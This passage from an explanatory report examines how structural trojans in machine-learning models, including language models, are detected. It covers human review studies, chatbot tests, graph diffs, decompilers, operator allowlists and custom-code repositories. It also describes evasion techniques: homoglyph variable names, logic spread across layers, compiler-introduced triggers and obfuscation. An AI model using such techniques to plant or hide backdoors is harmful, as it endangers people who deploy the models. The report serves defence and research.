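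dp / (dp + f(1 − p)) = 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0099999) ≈ 0.0009

or about 1 in 1,100. Before the scan it was 1 in 100,000, so the flag has made a trojan about 90 times more likely, and the model is still almost certainly clean. If an expert needed ten minutes to check each flag, checking them all would take 3,500 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

A scanner that caught all 21 trojans would add only two correct flags and still raise the same 21,000 false ones. Reducing false alarms would help much more, but the rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to roughly 1 in 100,000 for even half the flags to be correct. Many ordinary models contain gates, masks and constants, so a rule based only on shape is unlikely to reach that rate without also missing most trojans.

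The result also depends on how common trojans are, which nobody knows. If they were ten times as common as in the example, about 1 flag in 110 would be correct. A user can sometimes make a better estimate for a particular model. For example, an anonymous upload that imitates a famous model deserves more suspicion than the average file.

False alarms on a real hub would also cluster, as the game players show, because a rule that matches something a common export tool produces flags a whole family of models. A SoccerTwos player with a flag that other SoccerTwos players lacked would deserve a much closer look than one with a flag they all shared.

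## Can a person find the trojan by viewing the graph or reading the code?

In two small studies, most readers did not find the structural trojan, though a careful enough reader should be able to, since nothing in a model's graph or code is encrypted or inaccessible. Palo Alto Networks' advice on structural flags includes looking at the model in a graph viewer. A reviewer can do this with any file that contains a graph, and can also read the source code if the download includes it.

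### What a graph viewer shows

Netron is a free program that draws the graph stored in a model file. For an ONNX file, it draws a box for each node and an arrow for each edge, and the reviewer can click on a box to see the operator's settings, inputs and outputs. The toy spam filter would appear as a column of three boxes, MatMul, Add and ArgMax. With the trojan, a second path would leave x, pass through a few more boxes, and rejoin the column at another Add just before ArgMax. A reviewer would easily notice the extra path in a graph this small.

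Langford and colleagues suggest using graph viewers to look for distinct execution paths. But Netron doesn't run the model, so it can't show that the extra boxes return 0 for nearly every message and 1 for a few. The reviewer has to work that out from the operators and constants. Netron also needs a stored graph, so it can't draw one for a safetensors file, and someone has to export a model written in Python first. It shows a custom operator as a named box, without the code behind it.

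Another common tool, torchviz, draws a PyTorch model from a run of the model rather than from a file. Langford and colleagues report that it shows only components with parameters, which hides most structural trojans because their detectors have no trained weights. This is probably because torchviz draws the record PyTorch keeps for adjusting the weights during training, which normally leaves out calculations that involve no trainable numbers. In the spam filter, every step that computes T(x) from the message would be missing. The addition of T(x)s to the scores would probably still appear, but the graph wouldn't show where the added numbers came from.

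PyTorch can also print a summary of a model's layers. Langford and colleagues printed one for a small classifier with a trojan, and it listed only the classifier's ordinary components. The trojan was plain arithmetic in the function that runs the model, which PyTorch's summary does not cover. A list of trainable weights would similarly omit the s that Briglia and colleagues used, because they stored it as a buffer, an array that PyTorch saves with the weights but does not train. If someone exported their model to ONNX, s would be a constant in the graph and Netron could display it.

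### Why large graphs are hard to read

Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, one of the models that Briglia and colleagues altered, has 36 layers in its language part. If each layer exports as 80 nodes, an invented but modest number, the graph has 2,880 nodes, and a trojan might account for ten of them. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each node would need four hours.

Because the 36 layers look alike, a reviewer will probably study one and skim the rest. If a trojan altered only the 24th layer, the reviewer would have to notice a few extra boxes among many near-identical layers. Source code is easier to check in this respect because it usually describes a repeated layer once.

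A viewer may also draw several nodes as a single box, which the reviewer has to open to see what is inside. This can happen with an ONNX function, which is a group of nodes that the file defines and the main graph uses as if it were one node. It can also happen with a conditional node, which contains a small graph for each of its branches. A function's name is not a reliable guide to its contents, since whoever made the file chose it.

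Compilers also hide detail when they merge several operations into one to make a model run faster. Langford and colleagues want reviewers to check the graph after all such optimisations, although they admit that the trojan is harder to detect at that stage. They consider the compiled graph one of the most interpretable places to look for a split path. Their main reservations are that harmless models such as YOLOv5 can look similar to trojaned ones and that someone can deliberately obfuscate a graph.

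They also offer a shortcut, in which the reviewer starts where an attacker who doesn't know the weights could detect a trigger, such as the raw input or the final output. The reviewer then follows the data and checks that nothing interferes with it on the way to the trainable layers. In the spam filter, the reviewer would start at x, see two arrows, and follow both. This saves a lot of reading, but it is less safe for a model that comes with trained weights, because an attacker who had those weights could, in principle, also learn what some of the numbers inside the network mean.

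Nobody seems to have measured how often people find a trojan with a graph viewer. Both studies gave their participants source code.

### Eleven reviewers with two minutes per model

Langford and colleagues recruited 11 people from one university's computer science department. Five were undergraduates, one was a graduate, and five were PhD candidates in fields related to machine learning. The participants read Python code in PyCharm, a code editor, and could explore the files as they liked.

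The researchers built six trojans, each in a different well-known image model, and designed them to be hard to detect. The paper describes twelve types of structural trojan. A minimal version of each added between 6 and somewhat more than 100 lines of code, with a median of 9, while a standard model definition has hundreds or thousands of lines.

In the preference task, participants did not yet know about structural trojans. They saw the code of two models, had a minute to read each, and said which they preferred and why. The results add up to 55 choices, five per participant. In 36 of these, only one model had a trojan, and participants preferred it 12 times (33%).

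The task can't show whether a figure below 50% means that people sensed something wrong. Each pair consisted of two different models, such as AlexNet and ResNet, and people had strong preferences between models regardless of trojans. All ten participants who compared a vision transformer with MobileNetV3 chose the transformer, although neither model had a trojan. The reasons participants usually gave were simplicity, coding style and familiarity. They gave suspicion as their main reason for only five of the 36 choices, and in one of those five they chose the model with the trojan.

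For the detection task, the researchers explained what a structural trojan does and told participants that the models might contain one. Participants then had two minutes per model to point out anything suspicious. They carried out 55 reviews, 30 of them on models with a trojan:

| Model with a trojan | Reviews | Trojan found | Harmless part suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ConvNeXt | 6 | 4 | 3 |
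| EfficientNetV2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GoogLeNet | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| MobileNetV2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Swin Transformer | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 30 | 11 | 17 |

The February 2024 preprint gives two detection rates that seem to conflict. The abstract gives 37% (11 of 30), while the results section reports that participants identified backdoors in 10 of 55 cases, or 18%. The 37% figure is better. The 55 cases include 25 reviews of clean models, which had no trojan to find. The 10 looks like a mistake, because the preprint also prints 10 as the total of a column whose rows add up to 11, next to a percentage that is correct only for 11.

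The results section also gives a "misidentification rate" of 74%. This matches the share of suspicions that were about something harmless, based on the preprint's printed totals of 29 false suspicions and 10 correct ones. The individual rows add up to 27 and 11, or 71%. This rate is different from the share of trojans that participants missed, which was 19 of 30, or 63%.

Detection varied widely between trojans. Participants made 8 of their 11 finds in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2, and found the trojan in 3 of 19 reviews of the other four models. The GoogLeNet trojan worked only from the network's output, so anyone tracing the raw input from the start would not have come across it. The Swin Transformer trojan used letters from other alphabets that look like an ordinary x, so several different variables seemed to have the same name. PyCharm displayed these letters slightly differently and warned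 that the file contained unusual characters, but five of the six reviewers still missed the trojan. This trick works only on people who read the code, because an exported graph contains the actual connections and a simple text search can find the foreign letters.

Even those who found a trojan were often unsure. According to Langford and colleagues, participants had low confidence in half of their correct identifications.

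### What reviewers suspected instead

The preprint sorts many of the false suspicions by type. The most common type, with 11 cases, was a standard technique that the participant didn't know. Function arguments came next, with six. Participants also suspected code that sets the starting weights, code that fixes the random seed, and unexplained numbers.

Participants were quite good at noticing where something could go wrong, but much worse at telling whether it had. The code they suspected most often downloads pretrained weights from a link, which is normal in a model definition. The code they suspected next most often rescales an image's colours with fixed numbers. Neither is a trojan, but Langford and colleagues point out that such suspicions were not baseless. The downloaded weights could contain a backdoor of their own, and attackers have exploited image rescaling in other ways.

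In 10 of the 25 reviews of clean models (40%), participants suspected something harmless. They were about as likely to raise a false alarm on a clean model as to find the trojan in an altered one. If a colleague reads a model definition for two minutes and calls it suspicious, it is useful to ask which lines they mean and what those lines compute.

Briglia and colleagues saw the same kind of mistake two years later. Several of their participants marked standard model operations or blocks they did not recognise.

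### Fourteen reviewers with a clean copy beside the altered one

In a study published in July 2026, Briglia and colleagues followed the earlier method but used newer and larger models. Their 14 participants were one master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. Each received four files: a clean and an altered version of the code for Qwen3-VL and for BLIP, which can find images that match a text. The trojan made up 1 to 1.5% of each altered file, and the researchers wrote it in the same style as the surrounding code.

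Participants first had 15 minutes to examine the files, choose the version of each model they preferred, and explain why. They did not know that any file might contain a trojan. Eight of the 14 preferred the altered Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the altered BLIP. Their reasons included how the code imported other modules, its style, how modular it seemed, and features that one version appeared to add. Some may therefore have mistaken the trojan for an improvement.

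These preferences are easier to interpret than those in the earlier study because both versions were of the same model, but they could still be due to chance. If all 14 people had chosen by coin toss, a split at least as uneven as ten to four would occur about 18% of the time. None of the 14 raised a security concern or pointed to the added code, which is more telling than their preferences.

The researchers then told the participants that the files might contain a structural trojan, described how it would behave, and gave them five more minutes. One of the 14 participants found the trojan in Qwen3-VL and none found the one in BLIP, a detection rate of just under 4% (1 of 28).

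Part of the gap between 4% and the earlier 37% is probably due to time. The Qwen3-VL trojan takes up about 19 lines, which the researchers put at less than 1.5% of the implementation, so the implementation must have more than 1,250 lines, and the two Qwen3-VL versions together more than 2,500. A participant who spent all 20 minutes on them and ignored BLIP would have had to read more than two lines a second. Nobody can follow unfamiliar code at that speed, so the study mostly tested skimming. The choice of trojan also matters, since detection rates in the earlier study ranged from 0 to 80% depending on the model.

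The participants also had a clean copy of each altered file, which few users have. Most code editors can compare two files line by line, which would probably have revealed the added lines within seconds. Briglia and colleagues do not mention whether anyone tried this.

### How hard the tests were

Real reviewers face a harder task than the study participants did. Briglia and colleagues point out that they gave their participants the right files, whereas a user who downloads a model would have to search a whole repository and its dependencies. In the detection tasks of both studies, participants also knew what kind of threat to look for. Trojans were common in the tests too, appearing in 30 of the 55 reviews in the earlier study and in half of the files in the later one. Someone who has checked 200 clean models in a row will probably read the next one less carefully.

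But a real reviewer can take days instead of minutes. They can export the graph, look up an unfamiliar function, or run suspicious lines separately to see what they return. They may also have more relevant experience than the participants, who were mostly students. Neither study describes any participant as a professional security auditor. A good auditor with a week to review one model would surely do better than 37%, but there is no data on how much better.

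Both research teams say their samples are too small for general statistics, and Langford and colleagues call their results anecdotal evidence. Their sessions were also conversations with an interviewer, which may have influenced what people said. Reviewers found a trojan in only 11 of 30 reviews, so the true rate for similar people and trojans could easily be 20% or 55%.

The studies are most informative about the few minutes many developers spend looking through a model file before using it. In that situation, people who weren't warned about trojans noticed almost nothing, and people who were warned missed most of them. Langford and colleagues conclude that manual filtering alone is probably insufficient. Briglia and colleagues agree, and built a monitor that checks a model's internal numbers while it runs.

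### Can a language model do the reading?

A language model can read a thousand-line file in seconds, including the parts that people skim. On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues tried using chatbots to find trojans. They tested GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time. They gave both chatbots the six altered models from their user study and two clean ones, using three prompts for each model. One asked whether anything in the code was suspicious, another asked the chatbot to identify a backdoor, and the last explained structural trojans and included an example of a trigger detector.

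| Prompt | Trojans ChatGPT identified (of 6) | Trojans Bard identified (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Is anything suspicious? | 0 | 3 |
| Identify a backdoor | 1 | 3 |
| Explanation and example | 0 | 2 |

Bard identified the trojan in 8 of 18 cases (44%), compared with 37% for the human participants. The preprint's claim that language models outperform people depends on this comparison, which covers one of two chatbots and a handful of answers. In several other cases, Bard missed the trojan but gave an answer that the researchers thought would help an expert find it. The explanation and example did not improve the results, and Bard twice refused to answer when given them.

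The wording of the prompt had a large effect on false alarms. When the researchers asked whether anything was suspicious, ChatGPT mentioned 59 harmless components across the eight models and Bard mentioned 23. When they asked about a backdoor specifically, ChatGPT mentioned no harmless components and Bard mentioned nine, all in models that did contain a trojan. Bard identified three trojans with either prompt, so its answers to the broader question gave a reviewer more to check without revealing more trojans.

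These results are now mainly of historical interest, because current language models are much better at analysing code than either chatbot was and would probably find more of the same trojans. But nobody seems to have published a test of this for structural trojans in 2025 or 2026, and Briglia and colleagues report only human reviews of their files. A new test would need newly written trojans, because Langford and colleagues' examples have been public since 2024 and a current language model may have been trained on them. It would also need plenty of clean models to measure the language model's false alarm rate.

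Without such a test, the most useful requests are those whose answers a person can check. A user could ask a current model to list every route from the input to the output and explain each operation that has no trained weights. If the answer includes an odd route, the user can look for it in Netron. An answer with no odd routes is weaker evidence, because nobody knows how many trojans the model would miss. The answer also applies only to the code the user supplied, so it would not cover a trojan that a compromised export tool added to the graph afterwards.

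## What does comparing a graph with a trusted reference reveal?

A reviewer who has a trusted copy of a model's graph, called the reference graph, can compare the received graph with it and only needs to explain the differences. This comparison is called a graph diff, after the "diff" tools that programmers use to compare two versions of a file.

A graph diff avoids the false alarms that skip connections, gates and masks cause in rules based on graph shape, because both graphs contain them. If someone adds T(x)s to the toy spam filter, the diff shows the added nodes and where they connect. But two untampered copies of the same model often have different graphs.

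### Why hashes and operator counts aren't enough

A hash is a short value computed from every byte of a file. If a downloaded file has the same hash as the publisher's file, the two are identical for all practical purposes, and a graph diff is unnecessary. A different hash only shows that at least one byte differs. The cause could be a trojan, an edited description, a renamed node, or the same nodes in a different order.

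Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025), in *ShadowLogic*, recommend hashing the full graph definition, because a checksum of the weights alone would miss a change to the graph. They point out that ONNX has no built-in integrity check and propose a public registry of graph hashes for official releases from companies such as Meta and Microsoft. Their hash would change whenever the connections or order of the operators changed, so it would be too strict for a model that someone has legitimately optimised or re-exported. For companies that redeploy models regularly, they also suggest automatically comparing each graph with a stored baseline and having a person review any discrepancy.

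Counting operators has the opposite problem, because a count ignores connections. An attacker could rewire an Add node that the model barely needs without changing the totals. Added and missing nodes can also offset each other, so seven added nodes and three missing ones give the same total as four added nodes.

### From two files to a list of differences

The best reference is usually the publisher's own ONNX file, as long as it comes from the publisher's site and not from the repository under review. If the publisher has released only code and weights, the reviewer can export a graph from those, ideally using signed source code.

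Both graphs should be exported with the same settings, including the exporter's version, the version of ONNX's operator set and the input size. An ONNX file normally names the program that made it, which is a good starting point for matching the settings, although anyone can edit that field. A reviewer who can't reproduce the settings can still run the diff, but it will list more harmless differences.

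The next step, normalisation, puts both graphs in a standard form. A program renames the nodes in a fixed order, replaces functions with the nodes inside them, deletes nodes that pass data on unchanged, and converts both graphs to the same operator version. The reviewer should keep the original files, because tools that rewrite graphs introduce errors. Schulz and colleagues cite tests by Louloudakis and Rajan (2025) of the ONNX Optimizer, the format's official tool for simplifying graphs, on more than 500 models. About 9% of the optimisations caused crashes or invalid models, and accuracy changed in nearly 30% of the classification networks.

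Then a program matches the nodes, starting from the graphs' corresponding inputs and following the data. Two nodes match if they have the same operator, the same settings, and inputs from nodes that already match. Applied strictly, this rule would leave everything downstream of a single inserted node unmatched, so practical tools look for the alignment that needs the fewest changes. onnx_diagnostic, a command-line tool for comparing two versions of the same ONNX model, aligns them by edit distance, which measures how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn one into the other. DiffONNX compares nodes, edges and stored constants, and can repeat the comparison after simplifying both models.

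Developers use these tools mainly to debug exports and speed up models, and nobody seems to have published a test of either on trojaned models. DiffONNX also calculates overall similarity scores, but these are of little use for finding trojans. If 186 of 190 nodes match, the graphs are 98% alike, and a trojan could be in the four nodes that don't match.

Finally, the reviewer has to explain every remaining difference. The safest way is to identify the processing step that caused it, apply the same step to the reference, and check that the result matches. This avoids the need to prove that two differently built graphs produce the same output for every input, which is hard in general.

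### How honest processing changes a graph

Most differences between a graph and its trusted reference have ordinary causes, such as optimization. *DiTOX* (2025), a paper on faults in the ONNX Optimizer, describes operator fusion and constant folding as standard optimization techniques, and reduced precision as a more aggressive one. Changes in the format and the exporter also cause differences.

| Cause | What changes in the graph | How to account for it |
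|---|---|---|
| Operator fusion | Several nodes become one, as when MatMul and Add become Gemm | Fuse the same nodes in the reference |
| Constant folding | Nodes that only combine fixed numbers disappear, and their result becomes a constant | Repeat the calculation |
| Quantization | Weights become low-precision integers, and conversion nodes may appear around many operations | Quantize the reference with the same tool and settings |
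| New format version | One new operator may replace a group of nodes, or a setting may become an input | Convert both graphs to the same version |
| Exporter update | The same model code produces different nodes, names or order | Export the reference with the same version |

These effects can be large. *NeuroDeX* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) counts 69 nodes in ResNet18, while *(A)iSpy* (2026), a paper on trojans in machine-learning infrastructure, gives 49 for its ResNet-18 graph. The difference of 20 matches the number of batch normalisation layers in ResNet18. These layers rescale numbers by amounts that stay fixed after training, so exporters often fold them into the preceding convolution layers. Folding probably explains the whole difference, although neither paper compares the two graphs.

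Fusion can also change the constants. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, compiled a tiny model with two operators that together compute

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0

The compiler merged them into

0.1x + 0.2

It calculated (0.3 − 0.1) / √1.0 in advance. The two formulas are equal, but the constant 0.2 has replaced 0.3. A diff would report this as a change, and the reviewer could repeat the arithmetic to confirm that it is harmless.

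The results may still differ slightly, because computers round after each operation and fusion changes which operations they perform. Chen and colleagues tested three compilers with three image classifiers on a CPU and a GPU, using 100 inputs in each case. The compiled models' outputs always differed from the originals, by at most about a millionth, and the predicted labels never changed. A reviewer who compares constants after fusion should therefore allow a tiny tolerance and investigate any larger difference.

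### Four nodes left over

Suppose a larger version of the spam filter has a reference graph with 200 nodes. Someone uploads a faster version, with a note saying they fused every MatMul with the Add that follows it. The reference contains 14 such pairs. Each pair becomes a single Gemm node, so the faster version should have 200 − 14 = 186 nodes, but the received graph has 190.

The reviewer applies the 14 fusions to the reference, normalises both graphs and matches their nodes. All 186 expected nodes have a counterpart in the received graph, which also contains four extra nodes. One of these, a Cast node right after the input, converts whole numbers to decimals. The same node appears when the reviewer exports the reference again with whole-number input, so it is harmless.

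The other three nodes form a route from the message to the scores. The diff also shows that ArgMax now takes its input from the last of them instead of the last Gemm. None of the fusions would produce such a route, and the uploader didn't mention it in the note.

This does not prove that the graph contains a trojan. The route could be a legitimate correction, like the earlier rule that helped messages without links. But the reviewer now has three nodes to understand instead of 190, and can ask the uploader what those nodes do. If the answer is unconvincing, the reviewer can discard the file and apply the 14 fusions to the reference themselves. Anyone who has a reference and can do the processing might as well do that from the start. A diff is most useful when the received version is hard to reproduce, or when a company wants to check its own export process.

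### When the reference is missing or wrong

A new architecture has no trusted reference. A fine-tuned model, which someone has trained further for a particular task, can use the base model's graph as its reference if only the weights have changed, but developers often change the structure too. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) examined 14 customised models, which had on average about 50 more tensors than the models they came from. One of them, YoloV8-SPD, had 406 new or modified pieces of code. A diff against the base model would list every legitimate change along with any trojan, and the reviewer would have to understand them all.

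A famous architecture may have several versions. Langford and colleagues note that PyTorch's official ResNet code differs from both the original paper's description and a popular community version. Users expect such deviations and seldom check them. If a reviewer picks a different version from the one the uploader used, the diff will contain harmless differences that don't come from fusion or exporter settings.

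The reference might also contain the trojan. If an attacker compromised an export tool and the reviewer used the same tool to make the reference, the trojan would be in both graphs and the diff would be empty. For the same reason, comparing two flagged SoccerTwos players couldn't show whether someone had tampered with the toolkit that exported both. A better test would compare an exported player with a graph that someone built independently from the model's source code.

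Childress and colleagues write that graph diffs also often fail when attackers spread a trojan's logic over many layers. This seems too pessimistic if the reviewer has an exact reference, because every added node would still appear in the diff, however far apart the nodes were. The claim is more convincing when the reference is approximate, because a reviewer looking at hundreds of legitimate changes could dismiss each small fragment of the trojan as another legitimate change.

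Finally, two graphs can have the same structure but different numbers. Suppose the spam filter's reference includes the legitimate rule that adds (0, 5) to the scores when a message has zero links. An attacker changes the link count in this rule from zero to two. The nodes and connections stay the same, but a message with two links and one exclamation mark now scores (3, 6) instead of (3, 1) and gets through the filter. A diff detects this change only if it compares constants as well as operators.

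In one experiment, *(A)iSpy* reports that a clean model and an attacked one had the same node sequence, tensor shapes and file size, so comparing those features would not tell them apart. If an upload is presented as an unmodified release, a reviewer can compare every weight with the original. That doesn't work for a fine-tuned model, because training may have changed almost all of the weights.

### The graph in the file may not be the one that runs

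ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running ONNX models, rewrites a model's graph to make the model run faster. A student report from the University of Rochester, *siddharth CS 290 Final Project Report*, describes several models that became much slower with the default optimisations, and two optimisations that made a model crash. These were ordinary faults, not attacks, but they show that rewriting the graph can have serious effects even when the file itself is fine.

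This supports Langford and colleagues' advice to check the graph after all optimisations, since that graph includes anything an earlier tool added. But the optimised graph is also the hardest to compare with a reference, so two smaller diffs may be easier. The reviewer can compare the downloaded graph with the reference, then have ONNX Runtime save its optimised version and compare that with the download. The second diff should contain only changes that the runtime's known optimisations can explain.

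Compilers turn the graph into machine code for a particular device. ImpNet is a demonstration in which a malicious compiler inserts a trojan that is in neither the source code nor the exported graph. Using an unmodified compiler, Chen and colleagues built models on which a trigger had no effect before compilation but worked every time afterwards. They also examined 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found natural triggers in 31, meaning input patterns that changed the prediction after compilation although nobody had planted them. A graph diff would probably miss both the planted and the natural triggers, because they come from tiny rounding differences, not from added nodes.

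### Recovering a graph from a compiled model

If a user receives only a compiled program, there may be no graph to compare. A reviewer can try to reconstruct one from the machine code with a decompiler. Li and colleagues built a decompiler called NeuroDeX, which uses a language model to recognise operators in the code and runs the program to trace how data moves between them. It then rebuilds the model in PyTorch. A reviewer could export the rebuilt model and compare its graph with a reference.

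NeuroDeX was tested on 96 programs compiled from 12 common models. It recovered nearly identical models from the 88 programs without quantization, although some operators needed correction by hand. For the eight quantized programs, the recovered models agreed with the programs on the most likely label 72% of the time on average, and only 26.4% in the worst case. Weights recovered from a quantized program are therefore too inaccurate for a close comparison with a reference, even if the structure is right.

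NeuroDeX might also miss a trojan. Li and colleagues assume that any input makes the whole model run, so they record the program's behaviour on simple inputs. This works for a trojan that calculates T(x)s every time, even when the result is zero, but it would not work for one inside a conditional branch that runs only when the trigger is present. To check a recovered model, they compared its outputs with the program's on up to 500 inputs. A recovered model that lacked the program's dormant trojan would still pass this check, for the same reason that a trojaned model passes an ordinary accuracy test.

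The tests covered only image models with at most 229 nodes. Li and colleagues warn that handling language models would take much more work, and that deliberately obfuscating the machine code could make parts of NeuroDeX ineffective.

Zen, a tool by Oygenblik and colleagues, chooses the reference from a library of known base models. It recovers a model's structure and the Python code that implements it from a copy of a running computer's memory, finds the closest base model, and lists the functions that someone has added or changed. In the researchers' tests, it identified the right base for all 21 models. Seven of these were the library models themselves, and the other 14 all had their bases in the library. The tests therefore don't show whether Zen would detect that a model's base is missing from the library.

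The similarity scores also show that structure doesn't reliably identify a model's origin. Two of the 14 customised models were structurally closer to the wrong base model. YoloV8-SPD scored 0.46 against YoloV8, its actual base, and 0.58 against the older YoloV5. A variant of nanoGPT, a small language model, was closer to ResNet, an image classifier, than to nanoGPT. Llama 3 scored 0.99 against Llama 2, even though the tested version had 1.3 billion more weights. Zen got these cases right because it also compared the code.

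Zen's list of changed functions would show a reviewer where to start looking for a trojan, but the reviewer would still have to judge whether each change was malicious. The prototype also works only with Python systems. Oygenblik and colleagues discuss extending it to compiled C and C++ programs but haven't done this, so the prototype can't yet identify the base of the standalone programs that NeuroDeX decompiles.

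## Would an allowlist of operators keep trojans out?

An operator allowlist doesn't need a reference graph. A program reads the operator and domain of every node and rejects the file if any of them is not on the list. The clean version of the toy spam filter would pass a list containing only MatMul, Add and ArgMax.

An allowlist can't keep out structural trojans in general, because an attacker can build them from operators that ordinary models also need. It can block operators that reach outside the model, for example to read a file or call Python.

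### What an allowlist keeps out

TensorFlow's operators can do much more than arithmetic. Its developers describe models as programs in their security guidelines, and warn that the operators available to a saved graph are powerful enough that users should assume the graph can run arbitrary code.

Scanners already have rules about such operators. Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners* lists the rules of ModelAudit, one of the tools in Ali and Case's comparison. These are some of its rules for formats that contain a model's structure:

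| Format | What ModelAudit looks for |
|---|---|
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Operators that access files, call Python functions or run system commands |
| TensorFlow Lite (for phones and small devices) | Custom operators, and operators that give access to the full TensorFlow set |
| ONNX | Custom operators, and references to data files outside the model's folder |
| TensorRT (for NVIDIA's graphics processors) | References to plugins and outside libraries |
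| Keras | Lambda layers and custom layers that could contain Python code |

ModelAudit checks SavedModel files against a denylist of suspicious operators. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT TF 300* describes an allowlist rule, which flags any SavedModel with an operator outside TensorFlow's standard set. This rule can catch a malicious custom operator that nobody has seen before. But the standard set includes operators that read files and call Python, so a file with those operators could pass.

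A safe allowlist for TensorFlow therefore has to be smaller than the standard set of operators, and someone has to decide which ones to leave out. The operators' names may not be enough to judge them by. *My model is malware to you* (2025) presents an attack that exploits hidden capabilities of TensorFlow's programming functions.

An allowlist is easier to build for ONNX. Its standard operators describe calculations and their order, and none of them opens a file, so the list can start with the whole standard set. However, an ONNX model can keep its weights in separate files and give their paths. ONNX's *External Data Security* explains how an attacker could make such a path lead to a sensitive file, which ONNX might then read or overwrite. An operator allowlist would miss this because the path is attached to the stored weights, not to an operator. According to ONNX's (2026) security assurance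 case, the ONNX library checks these paths itself.

ONNX also has a checker, but it is no substitute for an allowlist. It tests whether a model follows the format's rules, but according to the assurance case, a model can pass even if some of its nodes break them. Loading a model doesn't run the checker automatically. According to ONNX's documentation, the checker examines only the built-in domains unless the user turns on `check_custom_domain`. A graph with a custom operator can therefore pass. A program that enforces an allowlist has to check every node itself, including those inside functions and conditional branches.

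### Why ordinary operators are enough

Suppose an allowlist permitted only addition and multiplication by stored numbers. A trigger detector in the spam filter would then have to take this form:

T(x) = a × links + b × exclamation marks + c

To stay hidden, the detector must return 0 for ordinary messages. A message with no links and no exclamation marks gives c = 0. A message with one link and no exclamation marks then gives a = 0, and a message with one exclamation mark and no links gives b = 0. T(x) is therefore 0 for every message, so it can't detect anything.

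This allowlist would stop the trojan, but it would also rule out deep learning. Two layers that only multiply and add are equivalent to a single layer:

W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂)

A network with a hundred linear layers and nothing between them could do no more than a network with one. Developers therefore put an activation function between layers. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0. It acts as a condition, because only inputs above zero get through. A network that recognises animals in photos needs a great many of these conditions, while a trojan may need only a few. An allowlist limits which operators a model can use, but it doesn't prevent anyone from combining the permitted ones into a trojan.

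Removing comparison operators from the list would not be enough either, because an attacker can also build logic from activation functions and other common operators. The trojans designed by Langford and colleagues use only operators that ONNX supports, which is a similar restriction. In tests on CIFAR-10, all twelve types worked on every triggered image and did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

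A scanner could permit individual operators and forbid suspicious combinations of them, but the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with their length. With 20 permitted functions, there are 20³ = 8,000 possible chains of three and 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, chains of ten. Only a small fraction of these would be useful to an attacker, but Langford and colleagues found that the number of useful chains also grows exponentially. A denylist would therefore have to cover many more than the four-operation versions they counted. Their random search found further examples, with between three and ten operations, in under a minute.

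They also point out that an architecture can be biased less explicitly, for example so that a model discriminates based on a sensitive attribute. Such a design might contain no exact logic component for a denylist to match.

### Custom operators

A strict allowlist is much more effective against custom operators, whose code lies outside the graph, because it can reject them. ONNX Runtime's *add custom op* gives an example operator whose C++ code adds two lists of numbers. If an attacker changed that code to give a different result when the trigger was present, the graph would stay the same, so neither a graph viewer nor a graph diff could reveal the trojan.

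An ONNX file with a custom operator can't run until the user's program registers a library that contains the operator's code, as ONNX Runtime's instructions show. The code can also be a Python function, according to ONNX Runtime's *Creating custom operators using Python functions*. The danger is greatest when the person who uploaded the model also supplies the library. Few users can review a compiled library, and unless it runs in a sandbox, its code can read files or open network connections as well as change the model's answers.

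An operator's name doesn't reliably identify its code. *Custom Operations*, part of the documentation for NVIDIA's model server Triton, warns that Triton can't handle the conflict when PyTorch libraries use the same name for different custom layers. An organisation that needs a custom operator should therefore approve the exact library file, for instance by its hash, as well as the name.

Rejecting every custom operator is safer, but it excludes legitimate models that need one for speed or for a calculation missing from the standard set. Whether an operator counts as custom also depends on the software. Before Triton's 20.07 release, users had to add the operations of TorchVision, PyTorch's image library, as custom operations. Triton has included them since then, so users now rely on NVIDIA to supply the right code.

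### Models that need their own Python code

A repository can also supply Python code for the entire model, and then there may be no graph to check until that code runs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) counted such repositories on five model hubs and examined what each hub did about the risk as of October 2025.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Main safeguard for custom code |
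|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | Automated scans and warnings |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | General community guidelines |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | Warning after download |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | Prompt that asks whether to trust the repository |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | Maintainers review every contribution |

The total is just over 46,000, although the researchers round it to about 45,000. It includes some duplicates, because OpenCSG added a feature for copying repositories from elsewhere. The researchers attribute a large jump in OpenCSG's numbers to this feature.

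The count is also an imperfect measure of how many models need custom code. On the three largest hubs, the researchers counted any repository that had a custom-code tag or certain file names. One of these names, `__init__.py`, is common in ordinary Python projects. Some of the code may only prepare text for the model, without changing its architecture. When the researchers traced which files could run during loading, they kept 67,009 of 128,487 Python files, or 52%.

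Developers ship code with their models mainly because the models contain something that existing libraries don't support. Siddiq and colleagues cite new attention mechanisms, new ways to encode the position of words, and special preprocessing for a scientific field. A settings file can specify the number of layers, but it can't define a type of layer the library lacks. Without the developer's code, every user would have to write that layer themselves.

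Users created tens of these repositories a month on Hugging Face in late 2022, and the number peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. The researchers link the peak to the release of Llama 4 and Qwen3, two widely adapted families of language models. Their explanation is based on timing, but a popular new model would plausibly lead to many copies of its code. A trojan in the original code could spread in the same way.

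#### What hubs and libraries do about it

None of the five hubs isolates custom code while it loads. Hugging Face does the most automated scanning, but its scanners mainly read saved model files. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories they had collected, and none reported anything in the Python code that could run during loading. Hugging Face also gives organisations verified badges, which confirm their identity but don't mean that anyone has audited their code.

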